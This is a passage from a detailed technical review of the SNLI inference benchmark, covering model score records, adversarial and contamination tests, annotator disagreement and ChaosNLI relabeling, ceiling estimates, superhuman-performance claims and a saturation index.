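| CA-MTL | 2020 | Another multi-task model | 92.1% |
| Self-explaining RoBERTa | 2020 | RoBERTa with a layer that weights stretches of text | 92.3% |
| EFL | 2021 | RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI first | 93.1% |

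After the jump to BERT, gains became small again. The listed record rose by one point in total from SJRC to self-explaining RoBERTa, with no single step larger than 0.3 points. The list omits the 92.9% that *Adversarial NLI* reports for RoBERTa with extra training data. That is higher than every test score in the table except EFL's, which appears to come from the development set.

### How much the pretraining method matters

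Wang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *StructBERT*, kept BERT's architecture and changed the pretraining tasks. Their model also has to restore the order of some shuffled groups of three words. Given two pieces of text, it has to decide whether the second came after the first, came before it, or comes from another document. BERT's version of this task has no "before" option and is so easy that BERT gets 97% to 98% right.

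StructBERT scored 91.7% on the SNLI test pairs, compared with 90.8% for BERT. Wang, Bi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the new pretraining tasks. They don't state the size of the BERT model in that comparison, however, and a second experiment gives a smaller effect. It uses versions with the same design and 110 million parameters, and each score is the average of eight runs:

| Pretraining | SNLI | MultiNLI | CoLA |
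|---|---|---|---|
| Both new tasks | 91.5% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Without the word-order task | 91.6% | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| Without the new sentence task | 91.1% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Ordinary BERT | 91.3% | 84.1% | 80.9% |

The gain on SNLI is only 0.2 points, or about 20 pairs. The word-order task did not improve SNLI accuracy but added four points on CoLA, where the model has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The lack of improvement on SNLI fits the earlier success of decomposable attention, which ignores word order.

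More pretraining had a larger effect than new pretraining tasks. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture and size as the large BERT, but its developers trained it longer and on more text. *Adversarial NLI* reports that, after fine-tuning on SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT scored 91.3% on the SNLI test set and RoBERTa scored 92.6%, a difference of about 128 pairs.

### EFL and the 93.1% score

In *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (EFL), Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021) turn other classification tasks into entailment. To classify the film review "I am in love with these actors", the model takes the review as the premise and "This is a great movie" as the hypothesis. If it predicts entailment, it labels the review positive. When there are several possible classes, such as types of news, the model tests one description for each class and picks the class whose description is most likely to be entailed.

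SNLI is already an entailment task, so EFL does not need to reformulate it. Wang, Fang and colleagues say that on sentence pairs their method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. The remaining difference is that the model trains on MultiNLI before SNLI, which helps a great deal when examples are scarce. With eight SNLI pairs per label, EFL scored 81.0%, while RoBERTa without the MultiNLI training scored 38.4%.

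With the full SNLI training set, they report 93.1% for EFL and 77.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The second figure is far too low to be a fair baseline. Its standard deviation across runs was 8.8 points, and RoBERTa's training can fail. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) saw some runs drop to 33.8%, and fixed the problem by increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training.

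EFL's 93.1% also seems to be a development score. It is labeled as one in the caption of the results table, and the paper gives SNLI's evaluation set as 9,842 pairs, the size of the development set. On those pairs, Aluguvelly got 93.1% by fine-tuning RoBERTa on SNLI alone. *Adversarial NLI* reports 93.2% for RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together, and training on that mixture gave 92.6% on the test set. EFL therefore probably leads the table because its score comes from a different evaluation set.

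### The reported 94.7%

Banerjee, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) reported the highest published accuracy, 94.7%, in *First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train*. They used a language model with 3 billion parameters to generate new hypotheses for SNLI's training premises. For the premise about a boy eating a banana while an elderly woman watches, it generated the contradiction "A young boy is eating a kiwi". They discarded a new pair if a classifier's label differed from the intended one or if the pair repeated an existing one. This left 467,683 of the 521,899 new pairs. They then trained a second model, UnitedSynT5, on these and the original pairs. The version with 3 billion parameters scored 94.7%, and the version with 335 million scored 93.5%.

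The generated data doesn't seem to have drawn on the test set. Banerjee and colleagues split their source data into two parts that total 549,367 pairs, exactly the number of SNLI training pairs with a gold label.

The test procedure is less clear. Before training, they insert a label into each hypothesis, as in "The hypothesis '…' is a contradiction of the premise". One passage describes three versions of each pair, one per label, which the model judges true or false. That method would be sound, because the model could try all three labels at test time. But the published algorithm makes only one version, with the pair's own label, and the classifier has three outputs instead of two. If the test inputs had contained the correct label, the score would be invalid. But the model would then probably have scored close to 100%, so 94.7% suggests that this didn't happen, at least not in so simple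 a form.

Another oddity is that the smaller model scored 93.5% on SNLI but 89.8% on e-SNLI, which adds written explanations to the same pairs. Banerjee and colleagues don't explain the gap. They also report no results without the generated pairs, so the improvement could come from the model's size. The 94.7% may be correct, but it is weaker evidence than the 92% to 93% that several groups reached with RoBERTa.

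### Language models without training on SNLI

Large language models can label a pair from a written instruction, with no fine-tuning. Aluguvelly tested two on the SNLI development pairs and compared them with fine-tuned models:

| Model | Fine-tuned on SNLI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 355 million parameters | yes | 93.1% |
| ELECTRA, 14 million parameters | yes | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 87.9% |
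| GPT-3.5-turbo | no | 66.7% |

The tiny ELECTRA beat GPT-4o-mini, a generally far more capable model. Fine-tuning teaches a model SNLI's conventions as well as English. The prompt for the GPT models instructed them to give one of the three labels but omitted SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same photo. Many of the dataset's contradictions depend on that rule.

Examples in the prompt can supply some of what the instruction leaves out. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models with pretraining only. On SNLI, the models did poorly with no examples and much better with one, and their accuracy levelled off at around ten examples.

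These are small or older models, and SNLI scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis explain in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) that developers have moved to broader tests, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and rarely report inference scores. They tested five small open models on MultiNLI and two other datasets, but not on SNLI.

### Broader ability

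Part of the improvement clearly extends beyond SNLI. DRCN scored 79.1% on the matched half of MultiNLI's test set, and RoBERTa scored 90.8% on the matched development pairs. RoBERTa also scored 84.5% on SNLI's hard subset, compared with 72.7% for DIIN, so better use of clues in the hypothesis can't be the main explanation. *Adversarial NLI* gives results on a set of stress tests, each of which targets one weakness:

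| Stress test | Sentence encoder from 2017 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 14.4% | 81.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | 28.8% | 62.1% |
| Negation | 48.8% | 61.9% |
| Word overlap | 50.0% | 67.9% |

The comparison somewhat favors RoBERTa, because the older model had no cross-sentence attention and RoBERTa was tuned on the development part of each test. Even so, the rise from 14% to 82% on antonyms is large, and antonyms require the same kind of word knowledge that ESIM lacked in Glockner and colleagues' experiment.

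Other changes to the input still lowered accuracy. Aluguvelly replaced words in the SNLI pairs with emoji, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 85.1%. Some of that loss is reasonable, since one emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy". Adding an empty phrase such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the hypothesis lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 3.4 points, even though it doesn't change the label. Training on examples with these changes recovered nearly all of both losses. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) also cites a 2019 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis in which BERT's accuracy dropped significantly when the test pairs came from a different dataset than the training pairs.

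### Adversarial NLI

The hardest test came from people who tried to make the models fail. For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), paid writers received a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. A model labelled the pair immediately, and the writer saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people checked the pair, and a third settled any disagreement. Only pairs that the model had mislabelled and that passed these checks went into the test set.

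In one pair, the passage defines melee weapons as those for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model chose entailment, but the correct label is contradiction.

The first of three rounds used BERT and passages from Wikipedia. The second used several RoBERTa models that had also trained on the first round's pairs. The third used stronger RoBERTa models and added passages from news, fiction, speech and instructions. The writers succeeded with 18% of their hypotheses in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third.

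| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All of ANLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 31.1% | 92.6% |
| The same, plus FEVER and ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 53.7% | 92.6% |

(FEVER is a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia.) Random guessing would score 33%, so the first model does slightly worse than chance. But the test set contains only pairs that BERT or RoBERTa had already got wrong, and in every round more than 80% of the writers' attempts did not produce such a pair. The 31.1% therefore doesn't measure RoBERTa's accuracy on passages of this kind in general, or show that it understands nothing about them. It measures how RoBERTa does on the failures of similar models.

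The two versions of RoBERTa have the same SNLI score but differ by 22.6 points on ANLI, so a model's SNLI score is a poor guide to its accuracy on ANLI. Some of the gain may come from the writers' habits. A version of RoBERTa with the same added training data but no access to the passages scored 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3, only about two points below the full model.

Madaan and colleagues tested later models, with up to 405 billion parameters, on the development pairs of round 3. The larger ones scored far above a fine-tuned BERT, but none passed 70%. These results date from 2024 and cover models not trained to follow instructions, so they are weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 would score.

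### Contamination of the test set

SNLI's test labels have been on the web since 2015, and a model whose pretraining data includes them could memorise the answers. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the first move past 88%. BERT scored about 91% after pretraining on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, which probably contain no labelled SNLI pairs. The risk is greater for later models, whose training text includes large parts of the web.

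Madaan and colleagues tested directly for contamination. They trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and searched the training text for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in the SNLI development pairs. Much of SNLI overlapped with the training text, but accuracy on the pairs with little or no overlap was virtually the same as accuracy on all the pairs. It should have been lower if memorised pairs had raised the score. The researchers suspect that most of the overlap comes from the premises, which were public captions before SNLI existed and don't reveal the labels.

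Only the larger model provides useful evidence in this test, because the smaller one never rose above chance on SNLI. SNLI's hypotheses average about eight words, so a search for runs of eight tokens can miss many of them. The result also applies only to the text that Madaan and colleagues used. For commercial models, whose training data is mostly secret, the main evidence is their scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 87.9% on the development pairs, whose labels are just as public, which is lower than one would expect from a model that had memorised them.

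## Annotator disagreement and the highest score a model can reach

The reported human score on SNLI measures how often annotators agreed with one another, and a model can beat it by predicting what most of them would say. Labels that researchers collected in 2020 suggest that a perfect predictor would score about 96%. In 2017 and 2018, however, 88% looked like the limit, partly because people seemed to score no higher. Gong and colleagues put human performance on the test set at 87.7%, just below their own model's 88.0%.

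### The 87.7% estimate

Ghaeini and colleagues describe the estimate as the average accuracy of each pair's five annotators against the gold label, which is the majority vote of those same five. A pair therefore scores 100% if all five agree, 80% if four do and 60% if only three do.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, report how often each result occurs in a set of about 10,000 SNLI pairs. All five annotators agree on 55% of the pairs, four on 28% and three on 15%. Leaving out the 2% without a gold label, the average is

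(55 × 100% + 28 × 80% + 15 × 60%) / 98 ≈ 88.2%,

which is close to the published figure.

One flaw, shared with SNLI's published agreement figures, is that each annotator's vote helped choose the label it is scored against. If five people picked labels at random and at least three agreed, their votes would match the majority label 65% of the time on average, although a random guess is right only a third of the time. A fairer test compares each annotator with the majority of the other four. When the vote on a sentence pair is 3–2, the other four are tied 2–2 for each annotator who chose the winning label, and the remaining two annotators disagree with the majority. If a tie counts as half right, the score for that sentence pair falls from 60% to 30%, and the overall average falls to about 84%.

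The same flaw explains why Ghaeini and colleagues report human accuracy as high as 97.2% on the training set. About 513,000 training pairs have only the writer's label, which is also used as the gold label, so the two match 100% of the time. The validated pairs have about 181,000 labels, of which about 89% match the gold label. The average across all these labels is 97.1%.

The second flaw has the opposite effect. Even if the figure for the average annotator were correct, a model could score higher, because the gold label comes from a vote, and a vote is usually more reliable than a single annotator.

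### Majorities and shared errors

Suppose that each label is simply right or wrong, that annotators err independently, and that each is right 89% of the time. The majority of five is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

0.89⁵ + 5 × 0.89⁴ × 0.11 + 10 × 0.89³ × 0.11² = 0.558 + 0.345 + 0.085 ≈ 0.989.

A model that always gave the right answer would then match the gold label on 98.9% of pairs, almost ten percentage points more than the average annotator.

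The real votes don't fit this calculation, however:

| Votes for the most common label | Independent annotators, each right 89% of the time | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 55.8% | 55% |
| Four | 34.6% | 28% |
| Three | 9.6% | 15% |
| Fewer than three | 0% | 2% |

SNLI has too many close votes and too few 4–1 votes, as one would expect if disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs. For example, if annotators are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 65% of the time on the rest, their average is still 89%. But the majority is right on 99.9% of the clear pairs and only 76.5% of the unclear ones, or 95.2% overall.

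Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a general form of this argument. They treat the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as a measurement with several sources of error:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here μ is the true label, β is the difficulty or ambiguity of the item, ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σ is a chance slip, such as one from tiredness. Averaging over many annotators cancels out the slips, along with individual tendencies that point in different directions. But β is the same for everyone who labels the item, so adding annotators doesn't remove it.

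When a sentence pair is ambiguous, adding annotators can make the majority label less accurate. If only 40% of people choose the intended label and the others share one misreading, the majority of five annotators is still right about 32% of the time, while the majority of a hundred almost never is. If both readings are reasonable, there may be no right answer.

### A hundred labels for each pair

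Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, measured these disagreements by collecting 100 new labels per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers 1,514 pairs from the SNLI development set and 1,599 from MultiNLI. They chose only pairs whose gold label received three of the original five votes, so ChaosNLI provides little direct evidence about the other 85% of SNLI.

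Nie and colleagues could not treat disagreement as a sign of careless work, so they tested workers on pairs with a clear answer. To find these, they collected 50 labels each for some other pairs and kept those on which more than 95% of people agreed. New workers had to label five of the clear pairs correctly, and 39.9% failed. Those who passed had a short training phase, and after that about one pair in ten was a hidden check. Nie and colleagues blocked anyone whose accuracy on the clear pairs fell below 75%. The remaining workers' accuracy on them levelled off at around 92%.

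The new majority differed from the gold label on 378 of the relabeled SNLI pairs, which is 24.97% of those pairs and 3.78% of the whole development set. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three for entailment and two for neutral, while the new vote was 93 for neutral and 7 for entailment. In another pair, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The 100 new votes split evenly between entailment and neutral.

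Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of people for another 100 labels on each of 200 randomly sampled pairs. The two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs, but the second group's matched the original gold label on only 77.5%. The change from the old labels is therefore mostly reproducible. Five votes are too few for such pairs, because a label that 40% of people choose gets a majority in about one five-person vote in three.

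The size of the vote may not be the only reason for the change. On the SNLI pairs, the number with a neutral majority rose from 677 to 813, while entailments and contradictions both fell. Nie and colleagues asked whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The published summary of their instructions doesn't mention SNLI's one-photo rule, without which many contradictions become neutral. This can't be the whole explanation, because contradictions also fell on MultiNLI, which doesn't consist of captions, and entailments rose there.

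### A rough ceiling near 96%

These results allow an estimate of the ceiling, the highest accuracy that a perfect predictor could expect. Suppose that such a model always gives the label that most people would choose from a large group. If it disagrees with the gold label only on the 378 changed pairs, it scores

1 − 378/10,000 ≈ 96.2%.

Using the 9,842 development pairs with a gold label gives the same result to one decimal place.

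The estimate assumes no majority would change among the pairs where four or five of the original annotators agreed. Nie and colleagues checked this only for 100 unanimous SNLI pairs, collecting 50 new labels for each. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone agrees and about 1.58 when the three labels are equally common. The unanimous pairs averaged 0.31, equivalent to a 94–6 split between two labels. The ChaosNLI pairs from SNLI averaged 0.80, or about 76–24. Changed majorities should therefore be rare among unanimous pairs. The 4–1 pairs are a larger risk because they outnumber the 3–2 pairs and nobody has collected new labels for them on this scale. If one in twenty of the 4–1 majorities changed, the ceiling would fall by 1.4 points, to just under 95%.

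The estimate could be higher if some majorities changed because the new workers did not follow the photo rule, since a model that had learned the rule could still match the original labels. The estimate also depends on the test set resembling the development set, which is safe to assume because the corpus's creators made both in the same way.

Scores above the estimated 96% are possible, but they would not show better understanding. The estimate applies to a model that predicts the majority label from the meaning of the sentences, and a model can also use clues to how the vote turned out. The writer's intended label is one of the five votes, and the wording of the hypothesis often reveals it. When people are evenly divided on a pair, a model that uses such clues could match the gold label more often than a perfect reader.

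Even if annotator disagreement limited models to 95%, that limit would be about seven points above ESIM's score. Disagreement explains some of the 2016 models' errors, but it can't explain why progress slowed at 88%.

### Model accuracy by level of agreement

Nie and colleagues trained nine pretrained models on SNLI and MultiNLI, then tested them on pairs from both corpora, sorted into five groups by the entropy of their human labels. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the group with the most human agreement to about 50% in the group with the least. There, most models scored below 60%, and some did no better than always choosing the most common label.

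RoBERTa-large scored 74.9% on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, measured against the original gold labels. A similarly trained RoBERTa scored 93.2% on the full SNLI development set. If the two are comparable, RoBERTa would make about 380 of its 670 errors on the 3–2 pairs, which are 15% of the data, and would be right about 96.5% of the time on the other pairs.

Many of the 380 errors are debatable. RoBERTa's accuracy rises to 78.7% when it is scored against the new majority labels, even though it never saw them in training. But this is still far below the 94% that the second group of annotators scored, so doubtful gold labels don't explain all of its mistakes on these pairs. Nie and colleagues asked whether it is useful to keep comparing models on the remaining errors, since a model can often do little more than guess which label the majority chose.

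### "Lost in Inference"

Madaan and colleagues studied the same question with larger language models that had not been fine-tuned. They examined 40 predictions by Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, that counted as errors on MultiNLI, and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every case. In one example, the premise says that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis calls annexing Cuba a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, which 69 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators also chose. The model answered neutral, as did the other 31 annotators.

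This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A reader who looks for ambiguity can find some in most everyday sentences, and the published examples come from ChaosNLI, which contains only pairs that had already divided annotators. Madaan and colleagues did not repeat the analysis for SNLI.

They did measure accuracy on both parts of ChaosNLI, against the old and the new majority. The table compares three of their models with RoBERTa and with the second group of annotators from Nie and colleagues' experiment:

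| | SNLI, old labels | SNLI, new labels | MultiNLI, old labels | MultiNLI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.4% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.9% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Second group of annotators | 77.5% | 94% | 66% | 86% |

On SNLI, the new labels make little difference to the language models' scores, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama does slightly worse. On MultiNLI, all three language models improve while RoBERTa gets worse. RoBERTa had trained on hundreds of thousands of the original labels and may have learned habits of the original workers that the new annotators did not share. If so, part of a fine-tuned model's score on close pairs comes from learning patterns specific to the dataset.

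Both groups of researchers also compared the models' probabilities with the full spread of human labels. If p is the share of people who chose each label and q is the model's probability for each, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

√(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), with m = ½(p + q) and KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ).

The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. On the SNLI pairs, the two groups of 100 annotators were 0.06 apart. The closest of Nie and colleagues' models was 0.22 from the human labels, and a model that gave every label a probability of one third would be 0.38 away. The most accurate models were not always the closest, and larger versions were no better than smaller ones on the MultiNLI pairs.

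Madaan and colleagues found smaller distances for the newer language models, and the larger models now matched people better than the smaller ones. The distance also shrank steadily during training but remained much larger than the distance between two groups of people. Fine-tuning does little to encourage a good score on this measure, because it rewards a model for giving the single gold label as much probability as possible, even where people would split evenly.

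### Separating errors from real disagreement

A spread of labels doesn't show why people disagreed. In the headphones pair, the seven votes for entailment could come from people who think that anyone wearing headphones is listening to music, or from people who clicked the wrong button. ChaosNLI's workers got about 8% of the clear pairs wrong, so mistakes alone could account for seven votes in a hundred.

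Asking annotators to explain their labels can help separate mistakes from valid disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this in 2024 for VariErr NLI, a dataset that *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes in detail. Four annotators labelled about 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give a pair more than one label, and they produced 1,933 labels with explanations. In a second round, all four judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. A minority label with a sound explanation is evidence that the pair has a second valid reading, while a label whose explanation fails is probably a mistake.

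Having people write and check explanations for 500 pairs takes a lot of work. *EVADE* (2025) tests whether language models can do it instead. Chew and colleagues applied their statistical model to VariErr and found evidence that the item, the annotator and the occasion affect the labels. They also developed a version of the model in which each annotator can have a different true label, and a test of which version fits a task better. The choice matters because a vote that counts as an error when all annotators share one true label can be correct when each has their own.

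Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether annotators disagree more about hypotheses that contain words like "no", "every" and "most". These words change which inferences are valid, so annotators should disagree more if people lose track of them. For example, "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals do. Choi used a program to find such words in all 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. The words explained only a few percent of the variation in entropy, and the small average difference depended on how many mistakes the program made.

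Annotators disagree on many pairs that involve no tricky logic. In one pair, the premise is that tourist offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some are very unhelpful. Of 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. They probably disagreed about what "can be" suggests in ordinary speech. Better instructions might reduce this disagreement, but more careful reading would not.

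Language models are not yet a good substitute for a crowd of human annotators. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models voted on 1,000 ChaosNLI pairs. The paper compared their votes with the human votes using total variation distance, the share of votes that would have to change for the two distributions to match. This distance rose from 0.19 on the third of pairs with the most human agreement to 0.35 on the third with the least. Some of the rise comes from having only nine votes, since nine people drawn at random would differ from an even split between two labels by about 0.14 on average. The rest fits the paper's explanation that the models make the same errors, so their nine votes are worth far fewer independent ones.

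Asking a model to predict the spread of annotators' labels directly has also worked poorly. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) reports that a model's predictions for ChaosNLI had three times the error expected from sampling annotators. The model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

### The dispute over a single gold label

Nie and colleagues want researchers to score models against the whole distribution of human judgements. They cite a 2019 experiment in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected 50 judgements per pair on a sliding scale and found that the disagreements were reproducible. If people reliably split 50–50 on the parachute pair, a model that assigns 99% probability to entailment fails to capture part of how people understand the sentence, even if entailment is the gold label.

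The case for a single label is partly practical. Accuracy is easy to interpret, as Nie and colleagues accept, and a distribution is expensive to measure. They paid up to about $0.50 for ten labels, so 100 labels for each of SNLI's 9,824 test pairs would cost up to about $49,000. Elangovan and colleagues add that people can reasonably disagree about how readable a text is, but that their judgments of whether one sentence follows from another should vary less. Using the raw distribution as the target would also penalize a model for failing to reproduce annotators' mistakes.

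A reasonable compromise is to keep the single label for pairs with high annotator agreement and use label distributions for the rest. Most SNLI pairs would still have one right answer, and nobody would have to decide whether the parachute pair is an entailment.

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, think that much of the trouble lies in the neutral label. They think it covers both pairs that give the reader no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction (true neutral) and pairs that give strong reasons for both (conflicting neutral). The label for one SNLI pair, for example, depends on whether two people hugging face the same way. They face opposite ways in an ordinary hug, but the same way if one is hugging the other from behind. The annotators split, so the pair has no gold label and is left out of the test, though Nighojkar and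 colleagues would call it neutral.

Neutral is the most common label among pairs with low agreement and the least common among unanimous ones. It also covers a wide range of likelihoods. In a later project, people rated the likelihood of some SNLI hypotheses from 0 to 1. One premise describes a singer performing on stage, and the hypothesis that the singer is on American Idol got 0.01. Another describes a boy playing in a kiddie pool, and the hypothesis that he is cooling off in summer got 0.89. Both pairs had originally received four votes for neutral and one for contradiction.

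To test their proposal, Nighojkar and colleagues trained five models with four labels instead of three. The models did worst when the fourth label was a catch-all for disagreement, and better when it came from splitting one of the usual labels into high-agreement and low-agreement versions. This is a good argument against a catch-all label but weaker evidence for two kinds of neutral, because splitting entailment or contradiction also beat the catch-all. Nighojkar and colleagues also had to infer the kind of neutral from the votes, since they had no record of the annotators' reasons. Explanations like those in VariErr could test the distinction between the two kinds more directly.

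### Claims of superhuman performance

Ghaeini and colleagues wrote in 2018 that recent models "surpass the human performance" on SNLI. The comparison is unfair to people, because the models were trained on over half a million labelled pairs to predict the gold label, while each annotator gave an opinion.

Elangovan and colleagues show how an average can hide the difference. They had Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, label SNLI pairs without fine-tuning, and compared its agreement with the majority label to that of the human annotators:

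| Original vote | Average annotator | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 100% | 80% |
| Four agree | 80% | 76% |
| Three agree | 60% | 61% |

The model seems to match people on the pairs where the annotators' vote was closest, but it is far behind where the vote was clear. Adding more ambiguous pairs to a test would therefore make the model look closer to human performance without any change in the model. The 100% in the first row is true by definition, since these are the pairs on which the annotators agreed. A new annotator would score lower, perhaps about 94% judging by Nie and colleagues' small check of unanimous pairs, but still well above the model.

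*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kinds of problem in SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two other well-known sets of language tests. On one SuperGLUE task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of those the models were tested on. Some human scores come from majority votes and others from averages. Where the tests' creators reported what they paid people, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Some reference answers are also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true".

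SNLI avoids the first of these problems because its human estimate covers the same test pairs as the model scores. But the estimate is an average, and some of SNLI's gold labels are doubtful. A model can learn the patterns behind these labels from the training data, while a person who reads carefully loses points on them.

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, used a better method for MultiNLI. They gave new annotators 20 practice examples, collected five labels for each of up to 500 test pairs, and scored the majority vote against the existing gold labels, which the new votes had not helped to set. Human accuracy was 92.0% on the matched half of the test set and 92.8% on the mismatched half, about 3.5 points above the estimates of 88.5% and 89.2% that Gong and colleagues had listed. Individual annotators agree with the gold label about equally often on SNLI and MultiNLI, and a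 similar gain on SNLI would put the human score near 91%.

Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative because people with more training might have done better. It is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.2 points for 500 pairs. Even so, RoBERTa's 90.8% on matched MultiNLI pairs is above the older estimate of human accuracy and slightly below the newer one, so the choice of method can change whether a model appears to outperform people.

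## Whether SNLI was saturated, and what a saturated score can show

By a definition from 2026, SNLI was stagnant in 2018 rather than saturated, because its scores no longer separated the best models but higher scores were still possible. This classification relies on results that were not available in 2018. The definition comes with a numerical index, and depending on one setting, SNLI's index value at the end of 2016 falls in either the very highly saturated or the hardly saturated range.

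### A definition and an index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are that close together but not near the maximum, the benchmark is stagnant, and a better kind of model may spread them out again. The definition leaves out human performance because human scores are often missing or unreliable, and because models that have passed them can still differ from one another.

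The index uses the top five models. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of test items. Then

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α), R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, S = exp(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, and R is that gap divided by SE. If all five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if S is at least 0.7, very high if it is at least 0.9, and very low if it is below 0.01.

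The exponent α is unusual. With α = 1, SE is the ordinary standard error for two models tested on separate sets of n items each. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which replaces n with its square root. The benchmarks they compare have between a few dozen and several hundred thousand items, and with α = 1 the largest would hardly ever count as saturated because their standard errors would be so small.

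### The index for SNLI

Akhtar and colleagues did not include SNLI, but its published scores are enough for the calculation. The five best results of 2016 are HIM at 88.6%, ESIM at 88.0%, Paria and colleagues' model at 87.6%, the re-read LSTM at 87.5% and the neural tree indexers at 87.3%. With 9,824 test pairs and α = 0.5, the effective test size is √9,824 ≈ 99.1, so

SE = √((0.886 × 0.114 + 0.873 × 0.127)/99.1) = √(0.2119/99.1) ≈ 0.0462,

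R = 0.013/0.0462 ≈ 0.281,

S = exp(−0.281²) ≈ 0.92.

With α = 1, the effective size is the full 9,824. SE falls to 0.00464, R rises to 2.80, and S is about 0.0004. The same steps give these results for other dates, using the scores that the Stanford NLP Group lists:

| Leaderboard | First and fifth scores | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 86.1%, 78.2% | 0.12 | near 0 |
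| Late 2016 | 88.6%, 87.3% | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| Mid-2018, without ensembles and GPT | 88.9%, 88.6% | 0.996 | 0.64 |
| 2021 | 93.1%, 91.6% | 0.85 | near 0 |

Some of these scores are doubtful. The 88.6% and 88.0% for 2016 come from a revised paper that may date from 2017. With the scores from its first version, the 2016 values are 0.95 and 0.01. EFL's 93.1% is probably a development score, and without it the 2021 values are 0.94 and 0.001. Neither correction changes the overall pattern.

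### Why the verdict depends on α

For models near 88%, saturation on SNLI counts as high if the top five scores lie within 2.8 points of each other when α is 0.5, or within 0.28 points when α is 1. The limit is ten times wider when α is 0.5 because the index is then calculated as if the test had 99 pairs. By the wider limit, SNLI was already highly saturated in June 2016, when the best score was 86.8%. The record has since risen by about six points.

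Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choice of α matters. Changing it from 0.5 to 1 hardly altered the ranking of their benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. They point out that most moved only to a neighbouring category. SNLI in late 2016, however, moves from the highest category to the lowest. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

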